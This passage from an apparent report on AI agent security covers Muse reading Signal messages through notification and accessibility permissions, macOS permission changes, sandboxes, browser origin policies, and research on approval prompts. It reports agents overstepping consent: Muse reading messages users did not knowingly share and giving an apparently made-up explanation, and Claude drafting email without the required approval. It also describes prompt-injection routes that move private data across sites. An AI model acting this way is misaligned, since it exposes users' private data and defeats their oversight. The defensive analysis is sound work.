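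Jeff Johnson also tried to reproduce the events. He concluded that if Muse had uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Aten's follow-up article suggests that he turned it on and then off again, and that Muse could still read Messages data afterwards. Heer notes that this could point to a security flaw in macOS. But if Muse had already copied the messages to Meta's servers, turning off access on the Mac would not have removed the copy.

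Reece considers Muse's explanation about the notification previews a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. The developers' tests make an undetected bypass of macOS unlikely, but they can't show whether Aten knowingly enabled the Connector.

The two settings also protect the user in different ways. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, and Muse cannot turn it on for itself, whereas the Connector is a setting within Muse. Once Full Disk Access is on, macOS will allow the read even if the user has declined the Connector, so the user depends on Meta's software not to read the files.

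### How Muse reached Signal messages

A second set of reports, in November, involved other permissions. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by Muse. One Meta employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read push notifications by default on Android phones.

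Reuters then repeated the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches how AI affects society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

| Device | Result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse retrieved message text | Access to push notifications |
| Mac | Muse retrieved message text | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
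| iPhone | The request failed | None found |

In both successful tests, Muse used permissions from its initial setup and bypassed the Connector, the tool that lets users choose which apps to link. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the iPhone result. A likely reason is that iOS gives ordinary apps no general way to read other apps' notifications or operate their windows.

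Signal encrypts a message on its way between devices, but the recipient's device has to display it as readable text. A program that can read the screen or the notifications can then read the message without breaking Signal's encryption.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. In a more detailed reply, reported in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026), Meta said Android users must opt in to notification access, and Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice in a settings screen. This conflicts with the employee's claim about the Android default. Meta also said employees use different versions of Muse from the public, which may explain the difference.

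Even if Meta is right about the consent screens, a user can agree to notification access without realising that it includes Signal messages. The Reuters tests are strong evidence of this access because the testers reproduced it. Other posts are much weaker evidence. Some employees received bank balances that weren't theirs, but Reuters couldn't establish whether these belonged to other users, and Meta attributed many apparent mix-ups to hallucination.

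### Permissions that carry more than their names suggest

In these cases, each permission's name suggests one use, but the operating system controls access and cannot determine how the app will use that access.

| Permission | A familiar use | What an agent can also do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access on macOS | Back up the disk | Read mail, message history and browsing data |
| Accessibility on macOS | Help a disabled person operate the computer | Work other apps' controls and read text in their windows |
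| Screen recording on macOS | Share the screen in a meeting | Read whatever other apps display |
| Notification access on Android | Show alerts on a watch | Read private messages in notification previews |

These broad permissions were easier to accept when the app had one fixed function. A screen reader needs to read every window, and users expect it to. A general-purpose agent may receive the same permission for one task and then use it for another. Muse could use notification access to read Signal and answer the testers' request, without needing a flaw in Android.

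Permissions can also combine to allow something that neither allows alone. Ben might allow screenshots so that his assistant can check the supplier's prices, and separately allow it to send mail to Alice. If an unrelated chat is open when the assistant takes a screenshot, the assistant can send that chat to Alice. Ben would not have seen this possibility described on either consent screen.

### Apple's response

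On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. In its notice, which Heer reproduces, Apple warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Apple also mentioned the privacy of the people those users were writing to, and said it expected the risks to grow as AI agents became more capable. In future, users could grant such access only through "very explicit user action".

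Apple said Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees called that "nonsense", given how many other apps use it. He accepted that Apple's concern about agents was well founded, but worried that Apple might restrict useful software unrelated to agents.

In macOS 27.2, one setting called Device Control and Data Access let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that the second beta of 27.3, released on 16 November, splits this setting into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for automation. Under the second setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages, and can make it ask every time. A menu-bar indicator appears while one app is controlling another.

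Users can now grant access to particular folders instead of Full Disk Access. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a dialog whose default button leads to this choice. To grant access to the whole disk, users must click a separate red button for each type of data and then enter a password. The extra steps make the consequences harder to miss, and the folder option gives users a practical way to grant less access.

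The changes apply only to new permission requests, so someone who gave Muse broad access in September keeps that access after upgrading. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) reports Apple's statement that an update had restricted the accessibility route, but macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 4 December.

Tsai, who develops Mac software, also wanted a read-only option. Without one, an agent that needs to read old invoices must also receive permission to alter them. Tsai further complained that apps couldn't tell macOS which folders they needed, so they had to send users to System Settings with written instructions. A later beta appears to address the second problem. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reports a feature called Private Folders that lets apps request specific sensitive folders.

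*System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) notes that an agent allowed to control an app can gain indirect access to some of the data that app holds. If Ben allows control of Mail, the assistant can work with Mail's contents even without Full Disk Access. The same post quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended and complained of getting new ones. Ben would have the same problem if he chose "ask every time", because the seven o'clock run would wait until he woke up.

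macOS 27 had already introduced other restrictions before this beta. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* covers one that affects containers, the folders where apps keep their own data. In earlier versions, an app that tried to read another developer's container triggered a prompt. macOS 27 refuses by default and shows no prompt, though the user can allow access in the privacy settings. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but the refusal can look like a missing file. An agent may then waste time searching for the file or try a more powerful tool.

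*Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes two further changes. Apple moved the user's TCC database so that a program with Full Disk Access could no longer alter the privacy settings stored there. The earlier design failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor resist tampering, because a permitted app could rewrite the permission database. Apple also extended protection to the data folders of selected apps outside its sandbox, including Firefox, but the data of MacPass, a password manager, remained readable. One user objected that the change blocked legitimate work on Firefox files meant to be edited by hand.

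### The advantage of the built-in assistant

Restrictions on outside agents may also protect the platform owner's assistant from competition. Heer argues that Apple will surely exempt Siri from the permission requests it imposes on others. In macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence have access to an app unless the user excludes it, whereas an outside agent must first obtain access. Even a better and more trustworthy agent would struggle to compete on those terms. Heer doesn't think Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but the restrictions could still have that effect.

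Users already trust Apple with the operating system, so Siri does not expose their data to another company. However, Siri can still make mistakes, and it may read messages from strangers, which Apple's ownership of the software does not make trustworthy.

Signal treats built-in assistants as a separate threat. It now blocks screenshots that would feed Siri AI and Google's Gemini, Starks (2026) reports in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*. The protection is on by default on phones. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), it does not cover the Mac app, so Mac users must exclude Signal in Siri's settings. It also can't protect a conversation if the other person's device allows an assistant to read it. Blocking screenshots does not prevent access through notifications, which Muse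 used on Android.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and processes a program can access. Its value depends on where that boundary lies. According to Paul, Meta tells Muse users that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. This can separate one user's agent from another's, but it doesn't limit what Muse reads from a phone through notification access.

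Coding agents often use a sandbox on the developer's own computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that uses security features built into macOS and Linux. The sandbox limits both file and network access for the agent's shell commands and every program those commands start.

Suppose Ben asks a coding agent to repair the script that renames his invoices. The harness runs each shell command inside a sandbox, where the command can change files only in the project folder. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each requested site against an approved list. If the script needs a site that isn't on the list, the proxy can prompt Ben to approve it. Process limits keep the command from interfering with programs outside the sandbox, and some sandboxes also cap memory and running time.

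These rules hold even when the model is completely misled, because they do not depend on it recognising a malicious instruction. That is a large advantage over telling it to be careful. If a web page tricks the agent into trying to overwrite Ben's tax records, the kernel blocks the write because the folder is outside the boundary. If the agent tries to send data to an unlisted site, the proxy blocks the request.

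The file and network limits depend on each other. A command with unrestricted internet access could send out any secret it could read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's connection. Read limits need particular attention because Claude Code's design initially let commands read much of the computer by default while restricting where they could write. The harness also sends command output to the model, so a secret the agent reads may reach the model provider even if the proxy blocks every other destination.

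Inside the boundary, the agent can still do damage. It can delete the whole project or write a faulty script that Ben later runs with his full permissions. It can also send private code to an approved site that accepts uploads, if the proxy checks only the destination. If the rules allow connections to a service, the agent can use any valid credentials it finds for that service, as the agent at PocketOS did.

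Sandboxes reduce interruptions because the user can approve a boundary once and let ordinary commands run within it. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies measured different things, so their figures can't be used to rank the sandboxes, and neither figure measures prevented harm. Fewer prompts should still help with habituation, the tendency to approve repeated prompts without reading them.

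A boundary poorly suited to the work also interferes with legitimate tasks, as in the strict setting that Davidovich and colleagues tested. Telling an agent in advance which folders and sites it may use is an easy way to reduce this interference. It does not weaken the boundary, because the operating system enforces the limits whether or not the agent follows what it was told.

A sandbox could give Ben's morning assistant access to the invoices folder, the supplier's website and the mail server, and block the rest of the laptop. It could not easily stop the assistant from sending the summary to anyone but Alice. Messages to Alice and to a stranger leave through the same encrypted connection to the same server, so the mail tool or the mail service has to check the recipient.

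## Browser origins and extension permissions applied to agents

An operating system treats a web browser as one program, even when a user has a supplier's site, a bank and webmail open in it at the same time. The browser therefore has to keep those sites apart itself. It does this mainly through the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another.

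An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

The scheme is usually http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the name of the site, and the port is a number that identifies one service on that host. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Here are some pages that Ben's supplier might run:

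| Page | Scheme | Host | Port | Same origin as the price list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | https | supplier.example | 443 | – |
| Order form | https | supplier.example | 443 | Yes |
| Unencrypted copy of the price list | http | supplier.example | 80 | No |
| Support forum | https | forum.supplier.example | 443 | No |
| Test server | https | supplier.example | 8443 | No |

When a page loads, the browser labels its scripts with the page's origin and stops them from reading anything with a different label. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a malicious site in one tab and a bank in another. The malicious site cannot read or change the bank's page, and it cannot read the bank's cookies, which include the records that keep a user logged in. The same holds if the malicious site embeds the bank's page in a frame, a window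 inside its own page.

The policy does not restrict people. Ben can copy a price from the supplier's page into an email, and the browser treats this as intentional. Wang and colleagues call this a manual flow of data, as opposed to the automated flows that the policy controls.

### How browsers limit extensions

Extensions, such as ad blockers, are small programs that users add to a browser. Many work on several sites, so the browser has to exempt them from parts of the same-origin policy. Early Firefox extensions ran with all the user's privileges and could write to any file or start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) studied 25 popular extensions and found that 88% did not need all these privileges. Restricting them would have been difficult, because 76% used more powerful browser functions than their work required. The paper proposed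 a new design, which Chrome adopted.

Suppose Ben installs a Chrome extension that highlights price changes at his supplier. The developer lists the permissions it needs in a file included with the extension. Some permissions cover browser features, such as bookmarks. Host permissions cover websites, in this case only the supplier's. The developer could instead request access to just the current tab. The extension could then read a page only after Ben clicked its button, and it would lose access when he closed the tab or went to another site. The developer can also make the permission for a rarely used feature optional, so that the extension requests it only when Ben turns the feature on.

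Chrome also divides the extension into two parts. A content script runs in the supplier's page, where it can read and change what Ben sees, but it has almost no other powers. A background part holds the extension's permissions and exchanges messages with the content script, but does not touch web pages directly. The content script's variables and functions are kept separate from the page's own scripts, so the page cannot tamper with them.

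This design assumes an honest developer who makes mistakes and a hostile website that tries to exploit them. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) tested how well the design worked in 100 extensions from 2011, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random. The study excluded deliberately malicious extensions, which call for other measures, such as screening in the extension store.

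Forty of the extensions had a total of 70 vulnerabilities. Keeping variables separate worked well, and only three extensions had a vulnerable content script. The background part was vulnerable in 27 extensions, mostly because it fetched code or data over unencrypted connections that someone on the same network could alter. Without permissions, all 27 would have exposed everything the browser could do. With permissions, 12 exposed the contents of all websites, 11 exposed less than that, and four exposed nothing.

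The division into two parts was less reliable. Carlini and colleagues examined what an attacker could do after taking over any of 61 content scripts without such flaws. In 23 cases, the attacker could have sent messages that made the background part use some of its powers. Developers had created these routes themselves, sometimes by accident. Chrome has since tightened its rules for extension code, partly because of this study, but the finding about messages is important for agents.

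### An agent at the supplier's website

Suppose Ben's morning assistant runs as a browser extension, and he reads his mail on a website. The price check then goes like this:

1. The assistant opens the price list. The browser attaches Ben's cookies, so the supplier shows the prices it offers him.
2. The content script sends the text of the page to the background part, which passes it to the model.
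3. The model compares the prices with yesterday's and writes a summary.
4. The assistant opens Ben's webmail, types the summary into a new message and clicks "send".

The agent has moved data from one origin to another, but the same-origin policy doesn't apply because no script has read anything across the boundary. Instructions can cross in the same way. If a customer review on the supplier's site contains an instruction and the model follows it, it may click something in Ben's webmail, where the browser would have stopped the review's author from running a script.

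The assistant can also use Ben's accounts on sites where he is not already logged in. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that agents built as extensions can sign in with autofill, even though they cannot open the browser's password database.

Extension permissions do not help much either. The assistant needs access to both the supplier's site and the webmail site, and it uses each for its proper purpose. The developer of a general-purpose agent cannot know which sites its users will need, so it is simplest to request access to all sites. Ben cannot grant access to the current tab at seven, because that requires a click and he is asleep.

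Dividing an extension into two parts also loses much of its value when the extension is an agent. The division works best if developers let very little pass from the page to the privileged background part. An agent's background part, however, has to receive the whole page, and what it does next depends on the contents. Keeping the extension's variables separate from the page's still protects the extension's code from the page's code, but a plain English instruction on the page can influence the model without running any code.

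Christodorescu and colleagues add that a script usually comes from an explicit address, so the browser can identify its source and confine it, but the browser cannot do this for a sentence in a model's context.

Data can cross origins even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, on pages that contained a frame from another site with private data, such as an inbox. They asked the agent to summarise the page and type the summary into a text box on it. In every run, private data from the frame ended up in the outer page. This was likely because the user had asked for a summary of everything visible. No data leaked when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained a hostile instruction. With hostile instructions, all five of the agents and browsers they tested moved private data across origins in many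 runs.

Products differ in how much they let the agent see. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browser agents in early 2026. They showed that a malicious page in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas could obtain the contents of a frame from another site, because Atlas let the agent read both and fill in a form. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack. In all four, only the agent's resistance to injected instructions protected the data. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and were safer, but their agents could do less. The researchers warned most strongly about Claude for Chrome, which could insert its own scripts into pages because it was an extension.

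### Chrome's sets of readable and writable origins

In December 2025, Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described a defence for Chrome's built-in agent. The browser keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not send the frame's contents to the model.

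These sets limit where data can go. With r read-only and w read-writable origins, each writable origin can receive data from every other origin in the two sets, so the number of possible routes is

w × (r + w − 1)

Suppose an agent collects laptop specifications from four shops and enters them in a note-taking site. If the agent can only read the shop sites, data can move between sites by four routes, one from each shop to the notes. If it can write to all five sites, there are 20 routes, and the agent could type the user's private notes into a shop's contact form. However, many sites require a click or a search before they show useful information, so the agent may need write access just to find it.

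A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot directly influence which origins it adds. If the agent or a page tries to open a new site, Chrome first checks whether the site is relevant. The agent could also leak data by putting it in a URL it generates, so Chrome allows generated URLs only if they are known and public.

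Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. If Ben had asked only for prices, it could veto an order. The agent then has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Because the Critic receives only a description of the action and never the unfiltered page, injected text cannot reach it directly, but it also has less information about why an action might be reasonable.

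Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or medical records. The agent needs the user's permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model never sees. It is also meant to pause before a purchase, payment or message, but Parker says only that it "will try to pause", because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise these actions.

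Browser code enforces the origin sets, so, like a sandbox, they do not depend on the main model's judgement. But a model helps choose which origins go into them, so a mistake can admit the wrong site. The first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the writable set. That may help explain why, a few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could still read frames from other origins. Parker gives no figures for blocked attacks or completed tasks.

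Origin sets also cannot distinguish between two actions on the same site. Ben's assistant may have to click through the supplier's catalogue to find a price, which makes the supplier's origin writable. The order form has the same origin, so the sets also allow the assistant to place an order, and only the Critic or a confirmation might prevent it.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

Rules about individual clicks could in principle allow a price check and block an order, but a click at the same position on the screen may open a menu on one page and delete an account on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) also found in *ceLLMate* that an agent forbidden to open a site directly still reached it by searching for the site and clicking on the result.

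Their system instead checks HTTP requests, the messages that a browser sends to a website's server. An order has to reach the supplier's server to take effect, whichever button the agent clicks. But a request is only useful for access control if the system knows what it does. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, which lists its security-relevant requests and the action that each performs. For the supplier, part of the sitemap and Ben's rules might look like this:

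| Request | Action in the sitemap | Rule for the morning run |
|---|---|---|
| GET /prices | View prices | Allow |
| POST /basket | Change basket | Refuse |
| POST /orders | Place order | Refuse |
| POST /account/address | Change delivery address | Refuse |

GET requests normally retrieve information, and POST requests normally submit it. The rules come from a set that the site's developers or another trusted party has written in advance. ceLLMate applies them in four steps:

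1. A language model reads the user's instruction and predicts which sites the task needs. It sees no web pages at this stage.
2. For each site, the model selects the smallest set of rules that allows the task and fills in any limits, such as a maximum price.
3. The user confirms or changes the selection.
4. A browser extension intercepts each request, looks up its action and applies the rule.

To enforce a spending limit on Amazon, ceLLMate has to read the order total from the checkout page and remember it, because the request that places the order may not include the total. The remembered total may be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out, so ceLLMate makes each action wait until the effects of the previous one are complete. A $50 limit on each order would still allow two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

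Meng and colleagues tested how well three leading models of the time selected rules for 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. The models chose exactly the right set in at least 94% of tasks in each category. They had more difficulty with limits, getting both the rules and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that needed one. A user who confirms the selection without reading it could therefore approve the wrong amount.

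The ceLLMate paper t
ested enforcement on GitLab by simulating an agent under an attacker's complete control. It replaced the agent with 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and every attack needed other actions, so the test shows that the filter works but not how much harm an attacker could do with permitted actions. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap. The researchers did not measure how many everyday tasks an agent could still complete, because they considered the existing benchmarks inadequate for this.

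ceLLMate could solve a problem that defeated the sandbox in Ben's case. It reads requests inside the browser before encryption, so a rule could allow mail to Alice and refuse mail to anyone else, provided that the webmail site's requests state the recipient in readable form. It would not check what the message to Alice contained. Nor does it track whether untrusted text influenced a permitted request.

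Adoption is the bigger obstacle, because someone would have to write a sitemap for each site and update it whenever the site changed. Meng and colleagues wrote one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries, and compare the effort to documenting a programming interface. Zhou and Zhang observe that the precision of such systems depends on how well the intended restrictions map onto requests. ceLLMate also does not interpret messages sent over WebSockets, the continuous connections some sites use for updates, often with their own message formats. AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, attaches permissions to parts of the page instead of to requests, but it too depends on the site providing descriptions of what those parts contain.

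### Site permissions and logged-out browsing

Two simpler controls, site permissions and confirmations, work without help from websites. Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025 with settings that let users grant or revoke access to individual sites. These resemble an extension's host permissions, except that the user chooses the sites. Ben could use them to keep his assistant away from his bank. Access to the supplier's site would again cover both the price list and the order form, unless orders required separate confirmation.

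OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025 with a logged-out mode that limits what its agent can do on a site. In this mode, the agent browses without the user's existing cookies, so websites treat it as an anonymous visitor. It can't place an order on Ben's account, because the supplier can't tell whose account to charge. This removes the ambient authority that comes with Ben's session, and it works on any site, with no need for a sitemap or labels.

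Logged-out mode suits public information. Ben's assistant can use it to check a supplier's prices if the supplier shows them to everyone, but it needs a login if only registered customers can see them. In that case, Ben could ask the supplier for a second account that can view prices but not order, if it offers one. Logging out also doesn't protect information the agent already has. An agent that has just read Ben's mail can still type part of it into a public form.

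### Tasks that need several sites

A common objection to all origin-based limits is that useful tasks often involve several sites. Parker accepts this and gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping basket on another. The user wants the data to move between the sites, so a browser that blocked all such transfers would also block the task.

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard works out which origins the text draws on. If any of them differs from the page's own, it asks the user whether to allow the transfer. In the researchers' tests, this prevented every unauthorised transfer, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without SOPGuard but took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. When the agent has summarised or calculated the text,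 however, SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify the sources. The stronger models did this accurately, but the protection in these cases depends partly on the model's accuracy.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the origin is the wrong boundary for an agent. They built 28 linked test websites and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required data to cross origins. They chose the tasks themselves, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often data crosses origins in ordinary use. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a speaker by looking up its name on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, although the product name was harmless.

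SOPGuard also missed leaks within a single origin. In one case, a direct message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into the public profile. Because the address and the profile belonged to the same site, SOPGuard did not flag the transfer, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs.

Their own system, SPIDES, relies on websites to label the untrusted or private parts of a page. It blocked every attack in their tests, including the one on the profile, while SOPGuard let more than half through. For both results, the researchers assumed that an attacker controls the model's output whenever hostile content reaches it. The next table gives the average percentage of the 56 ordinary tasks that agents completed, calculated from separate results for two groups of tasks.

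| Model | No added defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 | 93 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88 | 86 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 90 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 67 |

Three models lost between 5 and 11 percentage points with SPIDES. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 9, apparently because SPIDES hid passwords and similar data that would otherwise have triggered the provider's safety filters. SOPGuard caused only small losses on any model. But these figures assume a user who is always available and approves every request during an ordinary task, and Ben would not answer any requests at seven in the morning. Agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task with SPIDES and 0.22 with SOPGuard.

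Origins can still serve as an outer limit, though the objection is a good reason not to treat every move between them as suspect. Ben's price check needs only two sites, so blocking the assistant from all others doesn't interfere with the task. The harder problem is inside his webmail, where a stranger's message, ten years of old mail and the "send" button can all share one origin.

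## Asking the user before each action

Sometimes no fixed rule can separate a wanted action from an unwanted one, as with the "send" button in Ben's webmail. The agent can then stop and ask Ben. His approval protects him only if he sees the request, understands what the action will do, can refuse, and gets requests rarely enough to think about each one. An approval that meets all these conditions is an informed approval.

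Suppose the assistant wants to order printer paper before a discount ends. The user can give informed approval if a prompt appears before the order is placed and shows the items, total and delivery address. The user must also be able to refuse without disrupting the assistant's other work, and must not have already faced dozens of prompts that morning.

### Early evidence from phones

In 2011, Android asked for consent once, just before an app was installed. The user saw a list of the permissions the app requested, out of 134 that Android defined, and could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues used an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 to test whether these lists worked. They used a model from research on warnings, in which people must notice a warning, then understand it, before it can change what they do.

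In both studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Just 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. One question tested whether people knew that permission to read calendar events does not include permission to edit them. Still, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had canceled an installation because of its permissions.

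Coding agents ask for permission when they need it, as Android apps have since 2015, which makes the purpose of a request easier to guess. But agents ask far more often than phone apps do.

### Prompts that never appear

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that some actions never produced a prompt. They set an email tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. That request was marked in the browser's technical log as needing no approval, so a model had apparently reviewed it in the user's place. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require a prompt every time.

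ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no approval settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval first.

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without access, but reopened sessions still had it. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

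A refusal can also be too narrow. If Ben refuses an order on the supplier's website, the assistant might try to place the same order by email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

### Commands that do not reveal their effects

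A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows the command it wants to run, but the same command can have very different effects depending on the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and then rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another the build instructions make it delete the source code and its entire history. The prompt is the same in both cases, so even an expert who reads it carefully can't tell which will happen.

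This is a practical problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action had gone through under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative. (Some reports involved both.)

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access, and runs the command in the sandbox. It then sends an approver model a short report of the files changed, credentials read and connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

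In a test of 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool could destroy a protected file, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's automatic approver. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The approver was a model, so the test does not show that people would decide equally well from such reports.

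A trial run works only for effects the system can reverse, so it would not help with Ben's email to Alice. The prompt can instead show the effect directly by displaying the email's recipient, text and any attachments.

### How often people say yes

Habituation to repeated prompts is also called approval fatigue. The largest body of data on it comes from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

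Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections must reflect disagreement about how to do the job rather than safety concerns, but people evidently read plans and form an opinion of them. The high approval rate for single commands does not prove that people have stopped reading them, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

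Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that allow certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything on the computer.

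Surveys suggest that developers know they are inattentive. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. But more than three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access.

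Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Warnings alone therefore seem unlikely to get people to review actions closely.

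### Fewer prompts in plainer words

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came close to testing whether a few clearly worded prompts work well, as they should if frequency and obscure commands are the only problems. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

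Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
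|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts for excess actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People approved 40% of the actions nobody had requested, even with only 18 prompts in plain English. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 35% let it read private messages. People can approve an action that looks helpful even when they are not tired and understand the prompt.

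The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the third group, and people who had chosen "never" for an action did not see prompts for it. Even so, letting users write rules does little if most of the rules still require them to decide each time.

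### The test with 1,053 people

To find out whether an automatic approver would catch dangerous commands better than people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in a special test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour the study was about.

In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, the part of Claude Code that approves or blocks actions without asking the user.

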